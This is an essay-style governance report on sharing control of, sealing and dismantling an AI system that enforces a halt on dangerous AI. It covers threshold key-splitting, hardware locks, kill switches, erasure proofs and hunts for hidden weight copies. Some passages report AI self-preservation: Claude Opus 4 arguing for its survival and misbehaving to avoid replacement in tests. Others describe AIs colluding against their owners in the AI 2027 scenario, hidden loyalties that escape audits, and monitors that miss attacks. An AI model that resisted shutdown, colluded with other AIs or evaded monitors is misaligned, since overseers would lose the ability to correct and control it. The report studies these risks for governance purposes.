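It uses a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and larger numbers of points determine more complicated curves. To split a key among five holders so that any three can recover it, somebody takes these steps:

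1. Write the key as a number. A real key would be enormous, but suppose it is 42.
2. Choose two more numbers at random, say 15 and 8, and use all three to define a parabola, q(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x².
3. Calculate q(1), q(2), q(3), q(4) and q(5), divide each by a prime number larger than the key, such as 101, and keep the remainders. They are 65, 3, 58, 28 and 14.
4. Give one remainder to each holder, then destroy the original key and the formula.

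Any three holders can now work out the key from their shares. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 65 − 3 × 3 + 58 = 244, which leaves a remainder of 42 after division by 101. Two holders learn nothing about the key. If they have only the shares 65 and 3, the key could still be any number from 0 to 100, because each possible third share gives a different key. More computing power doesn't help, so even a superintelligent AI could not work out the key from two shares.

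The outgoing holder should not carry out these steps, because whoever does sees the whole key. Cryptographers have since developed ways for the holders to create their shares together without anyone seeing the key.

Shamir explained why splitting a key into shares is better than copying it. A key kept in one safe is easy to lose, but each spare copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. With five shares and a threshold of three, the holders can lose two shares and still recover the key. A thief who then steals two of the remaining three has nothing useful.

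The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by drawing a new parabola that starts from the same number. A thief who steals two shares before the change and one after it can't combine them. But three officials who kept their old shares when they left could still recover the key together, so the agency would need a new key when several holders leave.

Some members may want more influence than others. Shamir's method also allows this, by giving some members more shares. For example, a company could give its president three shares and each executive one. An agency could similarly give a large contributor two shares, but if three shares are enough to control the system, a member with three would control it alone.

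The drawback of recovering a split key is that the complete key exists briefly in some machine. In Shamir's example, a device assembles the company's key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. Someone who had tampered with the device could keep the key. The enforcing system can avoid this for orders by checking three separate signatures, each made with a different holder's own key. That doesn't work for encrypted weights, because something has to decrypt them.

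### Tying the keys to the hardware

A rule requiring three signatures to use the system is only software, and somebody who controls the machines may be able to remove it. The holders therefore want the hardware to enforce the rule.

One way to share the system is to encrypt its weights so that no holder can decrypt them alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt a model's weights during training and a central or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. It presents this as a way to delay or control a model's release, and recommends combining it with other limits. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies a similar idea to several governments. Their project would encrypt its weights and give parts to nine founding members, at least six of whom would have to agree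 before anyone could decrypt the weights. This is meant to keep the United States, which would host half the computing power, from seizing the project's AI.

The holders could also control the chips through renewable licences, which Scher and colleagues mention too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs. In one, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence runs out. In another, thousands of small locks across the chip each check the licence separately, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. A majority of a chosen group of governments could sign the licences.

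Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari graded 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale and gave shared cryptographic control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative". Nobody had built a prototype, and designers had not settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. Metering built into the chips is more developed, but it would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years of work, then about four more years to become widespread. An enforcing system might get its own licensed chips sooner, because it could run in a few data centres, but it would have to wait for wider adoption if it relied on similar licences to stop everyone else.

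Encryption also protects weights best when nobody is using them, because chips must decrypt the weights to run the model. An enforcing system would run all the time. Engineers can do the decryption inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari found that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, as large models require. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older version, SGX. A government that hosts the data centre would also have years of physical access to look for a weakness. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

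Another idea is to split the model so that it is never all in one place. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) proposes putting different layers of a model on different servers, so that the operators can't reconstruct the model as long as at least one of them is honest. The user's computer passes the work from server to server. If each holder ran one server, any of them could stop the system by switching theirs off.

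*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists model splitting and computing on encrypted data as unsolved problems. Splitting a model is difficult partly because a piece of it, unlike one of Shamir's shares, contains useful information. A holder with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest, so the protection depends on how much computing power that would take.

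### What if someone already has a copy?

A split key offers no protection once someone has stolen a usable copy of the weights, because the thief can run it on ordinary chips that don't require anyone's signature.

The outgoing holder is the most likely source of such a copy. If that holder trained the system before the parties agreed to share it, it has probably had unencrypted weights for years. The parties could avoid this by training a new model on chips that encrypt the weights from the start, which is one reason to consider replacing the system.

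Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest making stolen copies useless by building models that can run only on particular hardware. They give this idea their lowest grade for readiness, which means it doesn't yet have a working prototype. They also warn that control may become impossible once dangerous models have spread.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) discusses models that work properly only on inputs altered with a secret key. Under existing schemes, even a little further training can erase this protection, so owners have to add it again whenever they update the model. The paper offers a way to avoid that, but a thief with plenty of chips would probably try to erase the protection deliberately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system that prevents people from cloning software inside protected hardware. That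 could stop a holder from secretly starting a second copy there, but it wouldn't help with weights that leaked before the protection began.

### How many holders should have to agree?

The number of holders who must agree has to be high enough that a few corrupt holders can't misuse the system, but low enough that honest holders can still use it when some are ill, overthrown or out of contact.

Call the number of holders n and the number who must agree k. Let c be the chance that any one holder is corrupt and u the chance that any one is unavailable when the system needs an order. Misuse requires at least k corrupt holders, and paralysis occurs if fewer than k are available. If the holders' failures are independent, the chances are:

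chance of misuse = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n − i)

chance of paralysis = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × (1 − u)^j × u^(n − j)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. The table shows the results for five holders when c and u are both 10 per cent.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
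| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a threshold of one, misuse is as likely as if each of the five holders had a full copy. Requiring all five holders almost eliminates misuse, but a single absence would stop the system. With a threshold of three, the risk of misuse and the risk that absences stop the system are both slightly under 1 per cent.

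These figures assume that corrupt holders still sign legitimate orders, but a violator could bribe them not to. If either corruption or absence can stop a holder from signing, each holder has a 19 per cent chance of failing to sign, and the chance of paralysis at a threshold of three rises from 0.9 to 5 per cent.

Larger groups do better if the threshold rises with their size. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the chances of misuse and paralysis are each about 0.09 per cent, on the original assumptions. Forethought's threshold of six out of nine would reduce the chance of misuse to 0.006 per cent but raise the chance of paralysis to 0.8 per cent. But more holders also take longer to consult, which the formulas don't account for. A council that needs two days to collect five signatures would be too slow to stop a hidden cluster that can finish in 13 hours.

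The best threshold also depends on how bad each failure would be. Misuse could lead to permanent rule by one group, while a week's paralysis may do no harm if dangerous projects take months. In that case, the members might accept a threshold of four out of five, but they would have much less reason to once breakout time fell to a few days.

### When the holders fail together

Real holders are unlikely to fail independently. If three of the five belong to an alliance and always vote together, a threshold of three gives the alliance full control. If the alliance as a whole has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance of misuse is also 10 per cent, the same as with one owner. Raising the threshold to four lowers the chance of misuse to 1.9 per cent, because the alliance then needs another holder's vote, but it raises the chance of paralysis to 11 per cent.

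The nine founding members in Forethought's proposal are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they would need only one more founder to reach the threshold of six. Forethought chose them partly because of that experience with sensitive information. Their close ties would help them keep the weights secret but also make their votes less independent.

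Shared suppliers create a similar problem. Five rival governments might all keep their keys in the same company's device, and one flaw could expose every key. If the chance of this is 2 per cent, the total chance of misuse becomes 2.8 per cent with five holders and a threshold of three. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it is still 2.1 per cent, so the extra holders barely help. Nor can any threshold bring the risk of misuse below the chance that somebody is using a leaked copy of the weights.

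The holders could buy the devices that store their keys from different manufacturers, because simple devices don't need the newest chips. Finding separate suppliers for the system's own processors would be harder, because so few companies make advanced chips.

The holders may also all rely on the enforcing system for information. If it falsely reports to all five governments that a hospital data centre is training a dangerous model, all five may sign the shutdown order in good faith. Requiring a threshold of signatures does not prevent this. Each holder needs evidence that did not come through the system, such as reports from its own inspectors, before it votes.

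### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners have faced a similar choice between misuse and paralysis for decades. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes this as the "always/never" problem, citing Peter Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper leaders order their use, and never without such an order. Measures that help with one requirement usually make the other harder to meet. If political leaders give local commanders the power to launch, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but a commander might launch without permission. If every launch needs several approvals, an attack may destroy the weapons before anyone can use them.

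The United States has a threshold of one. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. Knight-Boyle mentions worries about erratic presidents and decisions made under extreme time pressure, and 61 per cent of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the arrangement. It can also fail if the president or the codes are unavailable. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card carrying his nuclear codes, and the FBI later found the card in the rubbish.

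Arceneaux reports that Russia's procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. Formally, this is a threshold of three out of three, but the president appoints the other two, so they are much less independent than three governments would be. The Soviet Union's successor states briefly tried joint command of its nuclear weapons, which is closer to what an international agency would attempt.

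Arceneaux classifies nuclear powers by when they give military commanders the ability to launch. Under "delegative" control, commanders have it even in peacetime. Under "conditional" control they get it early in a crisis, and under "assertive" control only late in one. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least likely to cause an unintended nuclear war, although a country that uses it may be less able to respond to a first strike. An agency that required five signatures for every shutdown would be using assertive control. If hidden projects became much faster, the agency would be under pressure to let the system shut them down first and seek approval afterward.

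The same pressure exists in cyber war. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* argues that defenders may need to be authorized in advance to act quickly, as some commanders were in the early nuclear age. A leader who gives such authority does not know exactly when or how others will use it.

Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which can do its main job for decades without anyone firing a weapon, an enforcing system might act every week. Some of its actions are easy to reverse. If it wrongly switches off a data centre for an afternoon, the operators can switch the centre back on, whereas nobody can undo a nuclear strike. An agency can therefore require different numbers of votes for different actions, which is hard to do with a weapon that has only one use.

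### Suspending the system and widening its powers

It should usually take fewer votes to suspend the system than to give it new powers. Members can restart the system if they wrongly suspend it, but if they wrongly let it read private messages or enter buildings, its owners might use those powers to stop anyone from revoking them.

With five holders, the agency could require two votes to suspend new actions, three for ordinary enforcement and four to widen the system's powers. On the earlier assumptions, corrupt holders would have the four votes needed to widen its powers only 0.05 per cent of the time. Honest holders would be short of four votes 8 per cent of the time, but they could usually wait for an absent colleague to return. They would almost always have the two votes needed to suspend new actions.

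The low threshold for suspension is risky because there is an 8 per cent chance that at least two holders are corrupt, and they might suspend enforcement while a friendly laboratory trained a dangerous model. The agency could limit the damage by making each suspension short, requiring a larger vote to renew it and leaving existing blocks in place. Each suspension would have to be shorter than breakout time by enough to find and stop any dangerous work that began during it.

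Forethought's international project would put kill switches in its data centres and give the leaders of all the founding members access to them, mainly to stop the United States taking sole control. This makes sense for a project that is developing AI, where a mistaken shutdown mostly causes delay, but shutting down a system that enforces a halt could leave the halt unenforced for a time. If any one of nine founders can stop the system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is a 61 per cent chance that a corrupt founder could stop it.

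Forethought also separates voting power from control of the keys that decrypt the AI's weights. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including changes to the AI's basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block such a decision but not make it alone. However, six other founders could decrypt the weights without American consent. The agency would need to settle in advance how to handle this mismatch between votes and keys, since a country that lost a vote might still be able to act on its own view.

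The designers also have to decide what the system does when its holders don't vote. If it stops unless a majority renews its licence every month, a war or a boycott could end enforcement by accident. If it continues until a majority orders it to stop, a director could try to keep it running by preventing the members from meeting. One compromise is to let narrow enforcement continue for a long time without renewal but have broader powers expire quickly. The system could then still switch off illegal clusters during a political crisis, but it would lose access to private messages.

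### Could rivals build a replacement together?

Splitting the keys doesn't remove doubts about what the outgoing holder put into the system. Rivals could instead design a new system that each side can inspect, then retire the old ones. This might suit the United States and China if each had its own enforcing system and neither would accept the other's.

The best-known example comes from AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China have built huge AI-run armies by 2029. Their AIs propose that both countries switch to a new AI, Consensus-1, whose stated purpose is to help both nations and everyone else flourish. The two existing AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. The United States then replaces the old model on all its chips under international monitoring.

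The scenario's writers explain separately how such a deal could work without trust. Developers would train the new AI to obey a treaty, and each government would watch the other install it. If one side broke the deal when the changeover was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. A government could hide some old systems in a secret data centre, but after the changeover the AI running its own infrastructure would be bound by the treaty to look for them.

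The idea is useful, but it deters cheating much less at the beginning. A government that changes its mind after replacing 2 per cent of its systems faces little resistance at home. The method also depends on knowing how to make a superintelligence follow a treaty reliably. According to the paper, this should be easy once someone has solved alignment, but is impossible today.

Hardware may cause delays too. In a later fictional scenario that reuses Consensus-1, the new system needs chips that can run nothing else, and factories take nearly a year to make enough of them. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power so that inspectors can be sure nobody is training a dangerous model. They then fit large clusters with devices that let auditors check for training, and gradually restart the data centres.

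In AI 2027, the deal is a sham because neither country's AI shares its owner's goals, and the two have compromised with each other at humanity's expense. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted aims of both and has no rival left to restrain it. People trust it for months because nothing goes wrong, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The story is not evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates a flaw in the procedure. The monitors could confirm which model was running on the chips but had no independent way to tell what it would do.

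Rivalry between governments would help catch some faults, because Chinese and American engineers would each have strong reason to look for a hidden loyalty to the other's government. But they might not look for a fault that served neither government. If each team relied on its own AI to inspect the design, and the two AIs shared a goal, both might approve it despite such a fault. Even without colluding, AIs that different companies trained in similar ways could miss the same faults.

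People therefore need to verify the builders as well as the finished system. They could keep the old systems out of the design, or use them only for work that humans and weaker, better-understood AI can check. Either restriction would probably make the replacement slower to build and less capable. The rivals could also agree on the training data and code beforehand. Ansari describes a method in which developers regularly record a model's weights and the data it has just trained on, so that inspectors can repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has suggested running such checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

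The method still needs research before anyone could use it in a treaty. If it worked, it would show that the model came from the agreed data and code, and make it harder for one side to add something in secret, but it would not show that the agreed training produced a trustworthy system. Audits often miss hidden loyalties even in much weaker models, so the rivals would be wise to keep a working way to shut down the replacement. They might also run it beside the two old systems for a while, with limited powers, although there would then be three enforcing systems.

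### Time pressure inside the group

Sharing also creates a political problem, because the holders may disagree about the future and expect their power to change. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg argues that a group can be in a hurry even without outside competitors, so a halt might not give people time to think, as its supporters usually assume it would.

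Cederborg makes his main example very favourable to the halt. In it, researchers have increased their own intelligence over successive generations of enhanced people. They build a limited AI that uploads them to computers, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, which would no longer take orders, or to take away a member's vote. They plan to study the sovereign AI's proposed goals for as long as necessary.

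The newest and most capable generation then discovers that the enhancement has changed its values. The others may take away its votes if they find out, and later generations may outvote it if it waits. Its members therefore have a reason to persuade everyone to launch the sovereign AI immediately, before anyone has properly studied that AI's goals. They could truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because another generation might secretly acquire strange values.

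Cederborg doubts that the group is guaranteed to notice a serious mistake in time. People may be able to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal without being able to tell whether the goal is a good one. His example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This version, which settled disagreements through a kind of parliament, would have given extra influence to people who wanted to hurt others. The flaw went unnoticed for years even though the proposal was well known.

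Cederborg's second example involves ordinary politics, rather than a very unusual group like the enhanced researchers. A large population controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds vote in a referendum can launch a sovereign AI. One side has enough votes now, but its share of the population is shrinking. If it expects to fall below two-thirds, it may vote to launch before that happens, despite doubts about the plan.

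A high threshold doesn't remove this pressure and may even create it. Suppose 70 per cent of voters support a plan and their share falls by one percentage point each year. They would keep a two-thirds majority for three years and four months, and a simple majority for 20 years. The lower threshold gives them more time to reconsider, but it also makes it easier for a bare majority to impose a permanent decision.

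The same thing could happen with keyholders. If four of five governments want to widen the system's powers, and one of the four will probably lose an upcoming election, the other three have a reason to vote on the change before then. A government that expects to lose its own key has an even stronger reason to vote early.

Cederborg doesn't estimate how often this would happen, and he acknowledges that each added detail makes a particular scenario less likely. He aims to show that stopping outside competitors doesn't guarantee a long period of reflection. His examples also assume that the holders can launch a sovereign AI. If the enforcing system can only stop forbidden projects, they have less reason to rush, though a faction about to lose its votes might still hurry to end the halt or extend the system's powers.

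The agency could reduce the incentive to hurry by requiring two votes, five years apart, for any decision that is hard to reverse. In the referendum example, support would have fallen to 65 per cent by the second vote, and the plan would fail. The side with 70 per cent would then gain little by voting early unless it expected to keep its support. Emergency suspensions and urgent enforcement would need to be exempt from the delay. A faction in a hurry would probably describe its plan as one of these, so someone outside the faction would have to decide which rule applied.

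## What would it take to dismantle the system, and could it be rebuilt?

Voting rules and split keys matter only while there is a working system to control. If the parties dismantle it, thieves can't steal it, and neither a later director nor a faction about to lose its votes can seize it. Deleting the weights also removes any secret loyalty in them, even one that every audit missed.

Dismantling also lets outsiders verify that the outgoing holder is giving up power. Satellites can photograph a demolished data centre, and inspectors can count scrapped robots, much as they could examine South Africa's nuclear sites after it dismantled its weapons. If a holder only hands over its passwords, other countries can't check whether it kept a copy. Countries that feared the system would have less reason to attack it once they could see it being dismantled. Destroying the system is also good evidence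 of sincerity, because a group that secretly meant to stay in power would be reluctant to destroy its best tool.

Future leaders could still order engineers to build another system, but they would need time, money, and many chips and people, and their opponents would probably notice. How much protection this gives depends on rebuild time, the time it takes to restore a dismantled or sealed enforcing system. But a long rebuild time also leaves the halt without its strongest defence for longer if somebody starts a dangerous project.

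### Degrees of dismantling

The parties can stop at any of several points. Each step in this table adds to the ones above it, and the times are rough guesses for a recipient with access to large data centres.

| Step | What remains | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | The complete system | Hours |
| Remove its means of action | A system that could find projects but not stop them | Days for remote access, months for robots |
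| Seal the weights in escrow | The same system, if its guardians release it | Days to weeks |
| Delete the weights | Chips, training data, code and experienced staff | Weeks to years |
| Destroy the hardware | Records, expertise and perhaps other people's chips | Months, or a decade or more if the chip factories close too |
| Disperse the staff and destroy the training records | General scientific knowledge | Unknown, probably years |

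Nobody has good figures for the later steps. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how long different actors would need to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI, and leave this as an open research question.

Removing the system's robots and its access to other people's chips may weaken the halt less than it seems. If the parties later switch the system back on without them, it could still tell human inspectors where to look. This works only if the police can act before the violator finishes. A system that is good at hacking might also regain some of its access by itself.

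Deletion is harder to reverse the more computing the original training took. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 12 days, so a recipient with the old code and data could retrain a model of that size in under two weeks and would spend longer testing it. An enforcing system might need 100 times as much training, which would take the same chips more than three years. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, three years of progress would cut that to about five days. The research that shortens a violator's breakout time also makes deletion easier to reverse. Retraining would exceed the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty, so the recipient would need an exemption.

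Destroying the hardware matters most as part of a wider cut in computing power, because the recipient could otherwise borrow another data centre. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could check by watching factories by satellite and monitoring their electricity use. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough. A moratorium would lengthen both rebuild time and breakout time, so it is one of the few measures that protect both the halt and people who fear a new ruler.

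The last step deals with what the engineers who trained the system remember, including which methods worked and which wasted months. The parties could find them good jobs in other fields, since unemployed engineers would be attractive recruits for a violator. The parties could also keep track of where the engineers work, which Barnett and colleagues consider already technically feasible.

Training records are harder to deal with, because someone could use them to build a new system, but auditors would need them to check the old one for secret loyalties and to find out how many copies of its weights anyone had made. Once the audit was over, the parties could destroy the training code and data but keep the logs showing who copied the weights and when.

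### Current shutdown and retirement practice

Governments and AI companies now plan mostly for the first step in the table, and they usually want to keep the weights.

Even switching a system off can be complicated. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explained that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers and has no single off switch. Companies are therefore building several ways to stop one. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The software company MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. Both approaches would suit an enforcing system, which has to log in to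 other people's networks and chips to do anything.

A way to stop an AI system is useful only if somebody notices the problem. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require operators of certain AI systems to be able to stop them from running, cut off their users and shut them down completely. It covers systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing in development and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a model unexpectedly causing ten deaths or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. A company that disobeyed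 could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

After such an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data. This makes sense after an accident, because investigators need to study what went wrong, but the bill would also leave a shut-down system intact and easy to restart. A government that wanted to dismantle a system enforcing a halt would need a different law, and might first have to repeal this one.

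Companies have their own reasons to keep old models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to bring old models back, to let researchers study them, and to allow for the speculative possibility that models have interests. If Anthropic ever built an enforcing system, the promise would cover that system too, unless the company made an exception.

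Evidence on whether models accept being shut down is mixed. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid replacement, while Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its real retirement. An enforcing system with Opus 4's attitude would have far more ways to resist, so the parties should remove its means of action before telling it the rest of the plan.

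### Why is deletion so hard to prove?

Witnesses who watch someone shred a drive can't tell whether a second drive exists. *Proving Erasure* explains that a server storing someone's data can never prove it didn't keep a backup, because copying ordinary information leaves no trace. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Alice sends Bob a safe and he returns it unopened, he can't read what is inside even if he later gets the key. Returning an encrypted file proves nothing, because Bob could keep a copy that is just as good as the original.

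The parties might encrypt every copy of the weights and then destroy the key, but the key is also data, and somebody may have copied it. Better code-breaking methods could one day make the key unnecessary.

Quantum physics offers a partial solution, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam use this in a method with four main steps:

1. Alice stores random bits in single particles. She encodes each bit in one of two ways, which she chooses at random and keeps secret.
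2. She uses the bits encoded the first way to scramble her message. The others are traps.
3. To delete the message, Bob measures every particle in the second way. This gives him the right values for the traps but destroys the information that would unscramble the message.
4. Bob sends Alice his measurements, and she checks the traps. If he had tried to save the message by measuring many particles the first way, he would almost certainly have got some of the traps wrong.

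If Bob passes the check, he can't recover the message even if he later learns the key. Earlier methods that met the same standard of security as *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needed many qubits (units of quantum information) for each bit of the message, and more for greater security. The 2026 method needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit for long messages. A one-terabyte model would still need over eight trillion qubits, vastly more than any existing device can store.

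Even with enough qubits, the method would prove only that Bob had deleted what Alice sent him. The guardians of a sealed system could in principle use it to show later that they had destroyed the system, if they had never held both the system and its key. But it could not show that the outgoing holder had no copy, because that holder trained and ran the system on ordinary chips.

### What a proof of secure erasure covers

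Engineers can prove a more limited claim about an ordinary computer, that its memory has been erased. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector makes the machine fill its memory with new data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then checks that the data is there. Someone could cheat by having another computer answer the inspector's questions. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based methods up to 2019 relied on the assumption that the machine was cut off from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with a condition that is easier to meet. The inspector times each answer, so a helper is no use if messages to and from it take too long.

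samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a version for AI hardware. The inspector sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for blocks from random places and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. In that time the processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation, but it would need at least 65,536 to work out a missing block, so it can answer only if it has stored the block.

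samdorey estimates from measured speeds that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours, because they are slow to write to. The operators would have to wipe the whole cluster at once, since they could otherwise move the weights from a machine that hadn't been wiped to one that had.

The wipe always misses a small amount of memory, because the machine needs some to run the wiping software. samdorey expects this to be less than one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). That is far too little to hold a large model, but a dishonest operator who could hide one gibibyte in each of about 930 trays could keep a one-terabyte model. Inspectors would have to check the leftover memory separately or destroy it.

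These proofs are useful for cleaning a data centre that the parties want to reuse. They cover the memory of particular machines at a particular time, and inspectors have to know that the machines exist. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish them from tools meant to defeat forensic recovery, so shredding is safer for drives that nobody needs.

Each side would also want to trust the equipment that runs the test. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya treats memory wiping as one layer of protection, alongside guards, cameras and records of network traffic.

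### Looking for a hidden copy

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes three ways inspectors deal with the general problem of proving that something does not exist. They start from what the other side has declared, look for gaps in the declaration, and account for as much as they can of some scarce resource that cheating would require.

The outgoing holder would begin by listing every copy of the weights, including backups and early versions. Inspectors would compare the list with access logs, purchase records and staff testimony. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and such programmes have a long history in other fields. They work best against large conspiracies. Suppose each person who knows about a secret copy has a 3 per cent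 chance of revealing it in any year. If ten people know, the chance that at least one of them talks within ten years is 95 per cent. If only two know, it is 46 per cent.

The scarce-resource method works badly for storage, because billions of drives exist and the weights may fit on one. The parties would do better to keep copies from leaving the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passed. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

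The taps would have to be in place before anyone trained the system. They also can't detect a drive in somebody's pocket, so guards would have to watch everyone who went in or out. A group that imposed a halt in an emergency would probably not have arranged taps and guards for a recipient that might not exist yet. If it had, the recipient would have much better reason to believe that no copy had left.

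### A secret copy in a disarmed world

The danger is that the outgoing holder publicly destroys its system and persuades everyone else to give up theirs, but keeps a copy, which becomes more valuable each time another holder gives up its system.

A halt makes a secret copy of the system a bigger problem, because rivals can't catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But under a worldwide halt, a secret copy could remain the most capable AI in the world for decades.

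The owner of a copy would also need somewhere to run it. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a one-terabyte model. A copy running on so few chips couldn't monitor the whole world, but it could help its owner break into other computers, plan a coup or obtain more chips. The limit was chosen with training in mind, so the parties might want a lower one after a handover.

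Fear of punishment may not be enough to prevent cheating. Cankaya explains that a would-be cheat is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the punishment exceeds the expected gain. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the punishment would have to be more than five times as large as the gain, and it is hard to imagine one that severe if the gain is lasting control of the world. Other countries would also have to impose it on somebody who might already be using the copy.

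Before they delete the system, the parties can make any copy of it less useful. They should replace every command key and cut the system's surveillance feeds, so that a copy would start with no way to act. They could also have the system look for the security flaws it would use to break into important networks, and repair them. A dishonest holder could have the system conceal a few flaws, but the holder's copy would still face better defences.

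The same uncertainty hurts an honest holder, which can never fully clear itself of suspicion. Rivals who suspect a secret copy may quietly keep their own systems as insurance, and then each side's suspicion is correct. The risk of a secret copy is one of the better arguments for escrow, because a sealed system gives the recipient something to use against such a copy. This protection is much weaker if the outgoing holder also planted a secret loyalty, since the sealed system might act for that holder.

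### Could a sealed system restart in time?

Escrow protects the halt only if the guardians can bring the system back before a violator finishes:

time to detect + time to authorise + time to restart + time to stop < breakout time.

Restarting helps only with a violation that people can discover but can't stop by themselves. If inspectors find 10,000 chips in one building, they can send the police. Suppose instead that a whistleblower reports a secret project that has linked 10,000 H100s in small sites across several countries, and nobody knows where the sites are. With invented numbers, the response might go like this:

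| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower comes forward after the training run starts | 20 |
| The guardians agree to a restart | 3 |
| They bring the keys together and decrypt the weights | 2 |
| Engineers reconnect the surveillance feeds | 5 |
| Engineers test the system | 5 |
| The system finds the sites and cuts them off | 4 |
| Total | 39 |

If dangerous training takes 10^26 operations and linking the sites doesn't slow it, the violator needs 117 days, and the restarted system stops the project 78 days before it would finish. After three years of 1.5-fold annual efficiency gains, the violator needs only 35 days and finishes four days before the system can stop it.

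The guardians could save five days by skipping the tests, but they would be running a very powerful system after three years in storage without checking that it still worked as intended. Keeping the surveillance feeds connected would save the same five days more safely. An ordinary inspectorate could use the feeds in the meantime, although it would also have to be trustworthy. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the violator would need 13 hours and would have finished weeks before the whistleblower spoke.

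Escrow also works poorly against an open violation by a large government. In the earlier example, the country that expelled its inspectors needed only 12 days, while the guardians would need 19 to agree, restart the system and stop the run. Remote switches on the chips would be a better defence in this case, and the parties could keep those without keeping the AI.

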